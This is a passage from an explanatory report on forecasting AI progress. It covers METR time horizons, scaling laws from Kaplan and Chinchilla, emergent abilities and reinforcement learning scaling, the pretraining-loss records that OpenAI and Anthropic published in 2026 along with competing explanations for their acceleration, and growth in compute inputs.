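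The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. To check that their curve was not just fitting noise, they fitted it to some groups of tasks and predicted results on the others. It predicted better than a straight line on all twelve measures, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

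Part of the growth came from crossing a stretch where longer tasks were not much harder, but this does not seem to undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. This seems to be because METR estimates each model's position from its results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of the exact length of task each model can do.

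Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their result matters more for predicting future growth, because nobody knows how difficulty relates to human time for tasks that take several weeks. If there is another stretch where longer tasks are barely harder, horizons could jump from one week to ten with little improvement in ability. Horizons could also stall while models kept improving, if difficulty rises unusually steeply in that range.

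*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon roughly tenfold because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 88% chance of success on a typical task of some length. If half the tasks are harder, with a 50% chance, and half are easier by the same amount on the logistic scale, with a 98% chance, the model's average is only 74%, because its chance falls by 38 points on the harder tasks and rises by only 10 on the easier ones.

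The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold error looks doubtful for the best models. METR fits its curve to results on easy and hard tasks together, so the curve should already reflect much of this variation. Nguyen and Fithian modelled the variation explicitly, and their success curves for the best models nearly matched the simple one.

Moss's other criticism is harder to answer. Four growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well in early 2026, but gave very different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, the horizon would pass 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. With growth that keeps accelerating, it would pass that point between July 2028 and March 2032. One of the four curves eventually levels off, so those data were also compatible with growth ending.

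METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola. It avoids curves that level off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

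## What scaling experiments show

The models on METR's chart differ in size, data, training method and much else, so the trend can't show which of these differences lengthened their time horizons. In scaling experiments, by contrast, researchers train many models that differ only in size, data or computation, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how a larger model would perform.

### Predicting the loss

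Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, where the error is −ln p if the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next.

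The loss followed a power law, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by 5%, provided the models had enough data, and ten times the computation cut it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, although they noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

They also concluded that developers with more computation should use most of the increase to make the model bigger. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. In one experiment, they fixed the computation at nine levels and varied the model's size at each. Small models did badly because they had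 too few parameters, and very large ones did badly because the computation ran out before they had trained on enough text. The best size at each level showed that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same computation as the earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and about four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU. Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the model, for long and short runs. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Later researchers found other causes of the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal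 Scaling* (2025) confirms that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because the next word can't be known with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

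The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that the original paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70.

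### What ten times the computation buys

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 5.9 × 10²³. The corrected formula gives a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

With ten times the computation, divided equally, the model has 221 billion parameters and sees 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss is then

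1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

The table continues the calculation. Its last column converts the loss back into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Operations | Predicted loss | Reduction from the last tenfold rise | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | – | 13.9% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 | 0.053 | 14.6% |
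| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.035 | 15.2% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.863 | 0.023 | 15.5% |
| No limit | 1.817 | – | 16.2% |

Each tenfold rise costs ten times as much as the one before and buys about two thirds of the improvement.

Every row is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters. Small errors in the fit matter when extrapolating this far. With the original constants, the first tenfold rise would reduce the loss by 0.067 instead of 0.053. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the reduction in the fourth row, so the formula predicts the next step much better than the final limit. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows in simulations that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extrapolate to larger budgets.

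Still, the loss can be predicted accurately when the training recipe stays the same. Marin, a project that releases its models and training data openly, published a forecast before its largest run, which used 10²³ operations. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the smaller models in the series. By comparison, the first tenfold rise in the table reduces the loss by 2.7%.

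### From loss to test scores

Most people care more about a model's test scores than about small changes in how well it predicts the next word. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two steps researchers usually take to predict a test score. They first predict the loss from the amount of computation, then use a second fitted curve, often S-shaped, to convert the loss into a score.

The second step is much less reliable than the first. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Trends also varied with the set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another that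 used different models and a different number of answer choices.

A team at Apple got better results by skipping the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

−ln Q = k / C^α

Q is the score, adjusted so that guessing earns zero, C is the training computation, and k and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose α is 0.3, so ten times the computation halves the right-hand side. A model that starts at 1% would then score 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% after successive tenfold rises in computation. Gains in test scores can therefore grow for a while before they shrink, even if the loss shows diminishing returns throughout.

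Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on twelve benchmarks, using training runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the largest run used to fit it. Their predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

These results conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than they seem to. The Apple team kept the data mixture and the ratio of text to parameters fixed and, when fitting the formula, ignored runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes related work in which models with the same pretraining data and the same loss had the same capability. So scores seem fairly predictable within one developer's recipe, on tasks that its smaller models can already do a little. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its average result on a set of programming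 problems from runs that used a thousandth of the computation, though performance on some individual problems fell with model size before it rose.

People outside the big companies can't run such experiments at the frontier. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models instead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network that learns from many past training runs how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. The network may do better because it doesn't assume that every task follows the same kind of curve.

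### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. They called these abilities emergent. If many important abilities appear this way, forecasters could not predict them from a smooth loss curve.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, an argument that *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others, a model with 50% accuracy per digit gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 3% at 70% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Someone who scores only complete answers sees almost no progress for a long while and then a jump, even though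 accuracy per digit rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real jumps might remain.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some emergent abilities that partial credit did not remove. They tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, and recorded the probability each model gave to the right choice. Like accuracy, this probability started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), mentions different evidence, that training runs differing only in their random starting point fall into two distinct groups.

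All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the jumps, but knowing this is of limited help to a forecaster. A user who needs a working program gains nothing from one that is 95% right, so the jump in usefulness can be real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. The forecaster also has to know how the smooth measure translates into complete answers. In Marin's own models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations, the probabilities of correct answers steadily improve while scores stay near chance, so Marin gets this relationship from other models that already score above chance. A forecaster can't do this for an ability that no model has yet.

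### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a shorter experimental record than pretraining. The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour is a GPU-hour). They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models solved 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. Their curve is S-shaped with a ceiling. The share of the total possible gain that a run has achieved after computation C is

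1 / (1 + (M/C)^s),

where M is the computation at which the run is halfway to its ceiling and s is the steepness. In one comparison s was about 2. With that value, a run has 20% of its gain at half of M, 50% at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M. Beyond this point, more computation buys very little.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000. This is impressive for such an unstable kind of training, but the prediction extended only to double the compute used for the fit, and the held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate competition, AIME, also rose, though the researchers did not try to establish how well such gains generalize.

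The ceiling depended on how the researchers trained the model. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about 2 points. Letting models write longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. A levelling curve may therefore mean only that one training method has reached its limit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which fits the same curve to models that practise proving theorems, adds that nobody can observe the true ceiling. However, its estimates changed little when the researchers removed the last 30% of the data.

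Training on one subject may do little for another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model got better while the other got worse. Early results also predicted later ones better for some subjects and training data than for others.

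Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They gave each model 1,024 tries at every problem, before and after training. Most commonly, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on its first try but solved fewer problems over all 1,024, which suggests that training had concentrated it on a few methods. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model could rarely do, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% over all tries. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase the number of problems a model solves in many tries, but a higher first-try score is not enough to show that it has.

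### Computation at the time of use

A trained model can also score higher by using more computation per question. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, across 19 open models, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of that computation, then levels off. Accuracy levels off early on easy tests such as GSM8K and much later on harder ones such as GPQA.

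Extra thinking can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 competition problems, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The fall may be partly noise, since one problem is worth 1.7 percentage points. The 12,000-token limit clearly doesn't apply to all models, because the frontier models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving on FrontierMath at far larger budgets.

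Giving a model more separate attempts at each question produces a similar steady gain, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* explains why. On any one question, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially as attempts increase, so a model that solves a question once in 100 tries will almost certainly solve it within 1,000. But benchmarks contain many very hard questions, so each tenfold rise in attempts lets the model solve another group, first those with a 1% chance of success per attempt, then those with a 0.1% chance, and so on.

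In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to compare the returns from scaling inference compute and reinforcement learning. On AIME, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart shows a similar rate, with a 10,000-fold increase across o1 and o3 raising the score from 26% to 88%.

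Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading developers were close to this point, and that after perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5, most further gains from reinforcement learning would require longer thinking. Developers pay for pretraining once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. Larger models may not avoid this cost, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds little evidence that larger models in the family it tested need fewer tokens.

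Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the figure of 10,000 uncertain, because it relies on slopes estimated from a few points on charts whose horizontal scale OpenAI had mostly removed. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold rise in compute as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. The cost of reaching a given score also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. To score 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. If costs keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a result that now needs 100 times today's inference budget would fit within today's budget in two to three years.

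Epoch AI's reply seems strong on cost, which has fallen fast enough that a high price at launch is a temporary obstacle. The dispute over reinforcement learning remains open. The ECI record kept rising in the year after Ord wrote, but Ord had allowed for some further gains, and developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use.

### When the method changes

All these curves show how results improve with more input if the method stays the same, but they can't show that anyone will supply that input. Ord stresses in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the steady gains come from exponentially growing inputs, which cannot grow forever. Three more rows in the table above would take 1,000 times as much computation.

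Training methods also change. Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. By that figure, using DeepSeek's scaling curve to estimate the computation Magic needed would have given an answer about 50 times too high. Changes after pretraining can matter as much. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that they can raise test scores substantially without more pretraining computation.

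Diminishing returns along one curve are therefore weak evidence that progress will slow over several years. A forecaster who relied on Kaplan and colleagues' curve in 2020 would have expected developers to need far more computation than Chinchilla used, and would have had no reason to expect reasoning models. But that forecaster could not have known that better methods would arrive, and today's curves are no better for predicting the next ones.

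## Pretraining loss over time at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies change their methods from one model to the next, so successive models' losses reflect better methods as well as more computation. Companies rarely published these losses until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's record. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large dataset. On this view, progress in pretraining is the best guide to progress in AI. Pachocki also wanted companies to base shared safety limits partly on loss, and considered this urgent enough to justify showing competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

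### OpenAI's record

OpenAI tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had kept out of their training. It tested each as a base model, after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. It published the results as log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

Suppose a model predicting Raschka's sentence "I really like chocolate" gives "really" a probability of 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.54, or about 4.6, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.6 tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" 20% would have a log-perplexity of 1.30 and a perplexity of 3.7.

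On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Log-perplexity then barely improved for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at about 0.876. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, although GPT-5.5 only roughly matched GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 was far better, and an internal model was better still. OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

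Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits a line with one bend to these figures, leaving out the internal model. In this fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. This means perplexity falls by about 2% a year before the bend and 14% after it.

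The size of the acceleration depends on how the trend lines are drawn. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A rough calculation from OpenAI's best models alone gives a figure near the bottom of that range. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the lowest loss fell by 0.018 a year. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, which OpenAI had by November 2026, it fell by about 0.066 a year, nearly four times as fast. This is lower than METR's main figure because it includes GPT-4.5, which in early 2025 reached a level that OpenAI's main models took another year to match.

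Even a fourfold acceleration is remarkable, since the diminishing returns in scaling experiments would lead us to expect the curve to flatten.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at METR's recent rate and almost three years at the earlier one. But there is little basis for saying what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The recent rate can't last long, because it would take the loss from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and the true minimum is above zero.

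### Does Anthropic's loss show the same break?

Anthropic released its own record of pretraining loss on 4 December, in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the scaling experiments of 2020, stresses that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning and considers this a serious drawback in a measure of AI progress.

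The record runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that because Anthropic measures loss on its own code, we can compare how fast the two companies' losses fell but can't tell which company's loss is lower.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The last point on Anthropic's chart is a large drop. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index. A single model at the end of a series can make a trend look steeper than it is, so Anthropic's next few models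 will help clarify the trend.

### Is the break real?

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated the returns from reinforcement learning, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small.

The small test set is less of a problem because OpenAI scored every model on the same code, so an unusually easy passage lowers all the losses. A more serious problem would be if newer models have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, and so have improved more on this test than on text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to find out how much this matters, using 19 reasoning models whose base versions anyone can download. Ivanov measured their losses on web text, code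 and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting other text too. But results on individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI used only one dataset.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that models of equal ability can have very different losses if their tokenizers differ. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens and the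 model predicts the whole passage equally well, the total is still 910, but the loss per token rises to 0.96. That rise would look like a reversal of more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its models may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the curve shows. The curve would then look too flat before 2026, and the acceleration would look too large. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a fall in loss in 2026. For the tokenizer to explain that fall, OpenAI would have had to change it again, to one with shorter tokens.

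The best reason to think that the acceleration is at least partly real is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, even though Anthropic used different code and different models. An artefact could still have exaggerated the break at OpenAI.

### A backlog, or help from AI?

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, that public information already accounts for most of the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. According to gw, it was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years.

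gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and use its accumulated computing power in a few larger runs that may have overlapped. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

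The nearly flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 fits this explanation well. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent rate, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, an average of about 0.041 a year, which is roughly a quarter of METR's recent rate.

Alternatively, AI may have begun to help find better pretraining methods. The timing fits, since AI agents were doing a growing share of the work at leading companies by 2026. If AI is the main cause, the fast rate could continue or even increase, because each better model would help develop the next. But Pachocki suggests that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests OpenAI doesn't think one had already caused the fall in 2026.

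Anthropic had no comparable flat period, so it should have had less of a backlog. The weaker break at Anthropic therefore suggests that much of the extra steepness at OpenAI came from catching up. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, and larger training runs may not explain it either. 凤凰网 reports that an Anthropic co-founder said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. This suggests that better methods and data accounted for much of the improvement at Anthropic, though it doesn't show whether people or AI found them.

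These explanations are compatible, and AI could have helped OpenAI work through its backlog. They do make different predictions, which the table sets out.

| Evidence | Help from AI | Backlog at OpenAI | Measurement artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models tested on new, varied text | the break remains | the break remains | the break shrinks or disappears |
| OpenAI's loss in 2027 | keeps falling fast | falls more slowly | no clear prediction |
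| Loss at companies that had no flat period | falls faster as they use more AI | no break | no consistent pattern |
| Dates when researchers found the new methods | mostly late 2025 and 2026 | mostly 2024 and 2025 | not relevant |

OpenAI could run the test on new text now. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. To separate human from AI contributions, OpenAI would have to disclose which changes in method reduced the loss, when it found them, and how much AI contributed. Without that information, the most reasonable view is that the acceleration is real, that the backlog accounts for a good part of it at OpenAI, and that AI's contribution is unknown.

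### Large gains at almost the same loss

Reasoning models arrived and the ECI rose faster between 2023 and 2025, but OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell, so loss alone was a poor measure of progress in this period. The next table compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as oaoage reports them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability score |
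|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability, mainly because o3 had far more reinforcement learning, which took place after OpenAI measures the loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The pattern is the same on a smaller scale at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

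Reasoning also can't help a model on this kind of test. To measure the loss, OpenAI gives the model existing code and records the probability the model assigns to the next token, so it can't write out any reasoning first.

Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using the 19 downloadable models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. A model released a year after another with the same loss would score 6.9 points higher on average. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%) happened at a fixed loss.

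Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. Companies that release their models openly can balance pretraining and later training differently. Still, about half of the improvement came with lower loss, rather than all or none of it.

Loss can also misrepresent how capable a particular model is. Ivanov gives an extreme, hypothetical example in which a model assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, even if the model is extremely capable. oaoage reports that Kaplan similarly warns that companies could change their loss figures through the way they train a model or format the test.

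### Why didn't the capability indices speed up too?

If lower loss makes models more capable, the sharp fall in 2026 should have shown up in their test results. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss only 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall from 0.876 to 0.76 would add about 40 points, plus any gains from reinforcement learning. One pair of models is weak evidence, but even half that effect should have been noticeable. Yet Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI.

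METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a 5 December research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the model uses additional output, for instance by turning a longer chain of reasoning into a better answer. Both indices let models write as much as they need, within broad limits, so improvement in either ability can raise the scores.

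On this account, OpenAI's models got better mainly at using additional output during 2024 and 2025, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 the base models improved quickly instead, and the indices rose at about the same rate as before.

The hypothesis explains why GPT-4o and o3 could differ so much at the same loss. It is less convincing about 2026, because it requires gains from additional output to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That could have happened by chance, or because OpenAI moved people and computing power back to pretraining. The slowdown would also fit Ord's argument that reinforcement learning would give smaller returns once companies had scaled it up.

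A jump in the quality of OpenAI's base models may not change the industry's record on the ECI much. The ECI tracks the best model from any company, and by November 2026 that was one of Anthropic's.

In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations but took longer to produce results at Anthropic. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from coding agents, though nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024, when agents weren't yet good enough.

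OpenAI's scores started to improve faster in 2024 while its pretraining loss stayed flat, so the effect of reinforcement learning can easily be separated from that of better pretraining. This is harder for Anthropic, whose scores and loss both started to improve faster within a few months of each other.

One could test METR's hypothesis by running old and new OpenAI models on the same benchmarks with a tight limit on how much they may write. If the hypothesis is correct, scores under the limit should rise slowly through the end of 2025 and then jump in 2026, while the benefit of removing the limit should grow mostly before 2026.

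## Inputs that drive progress and what could limit them

OpenAI needed chips, electricity, data, money and research to make its pretraining loss fall so fast in 2026, whatever caused the drop. Rapid progress can continue only while developers get more of these inputs or find ways to do more with what they have.

Effective compute is a rough measure that multiplies training computation by the efficiency gained from better methods. If computation grows by a factor of 4 each year, and better methods make each operation worth 3 times as much as a year earlier, effective compute grows by a factor of 12. If growth in computation then drops to a factor of 1.5, effective compute grows by a factor of only 4.5. Progress measured on a logarithmic scale slows by about 40%, because ln 4.5 is 1.50 and ln 12 is 2.48.

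| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Speed of progress on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 100% |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 81% |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 61% |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times | 44% |
| none | 3 times | 3 times | 44% |

If the first row describes the present and METR's time horizon depends only on effective compute, the 40% slowdown would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from about 3.6 months now to about 6 months. That is still slightly shorter than the seven months METR first reported in 2025. Growth in computation could therefore fall considerably and most people would still call progress rapid.

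### Chips and data centres

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record capacity for a single data centre has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024.

Anthropic's spending on computation has grown faster still, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grows about threefold. Some of the money pays for serving customers rather than training models.

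OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. They used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computation in 2025, so they have had plenty of room to expand. If their share was 25%, their use grows 3.5 times a year and the world's capacity grows 2.6 times a year, their share would reach 45% in 2027 and 82% in 2029. In 2030 they would need more chips than exist. From then on they could grow only as fast as the total supply, even if nobody else got any chips.

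Chip production might speed up before that. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. It shipped about 65% more chips, and each was more powerful on average. One quarter of fast growth doesn't establish a trend, though, and the wider market has grown more slowly since its surge in 2023.

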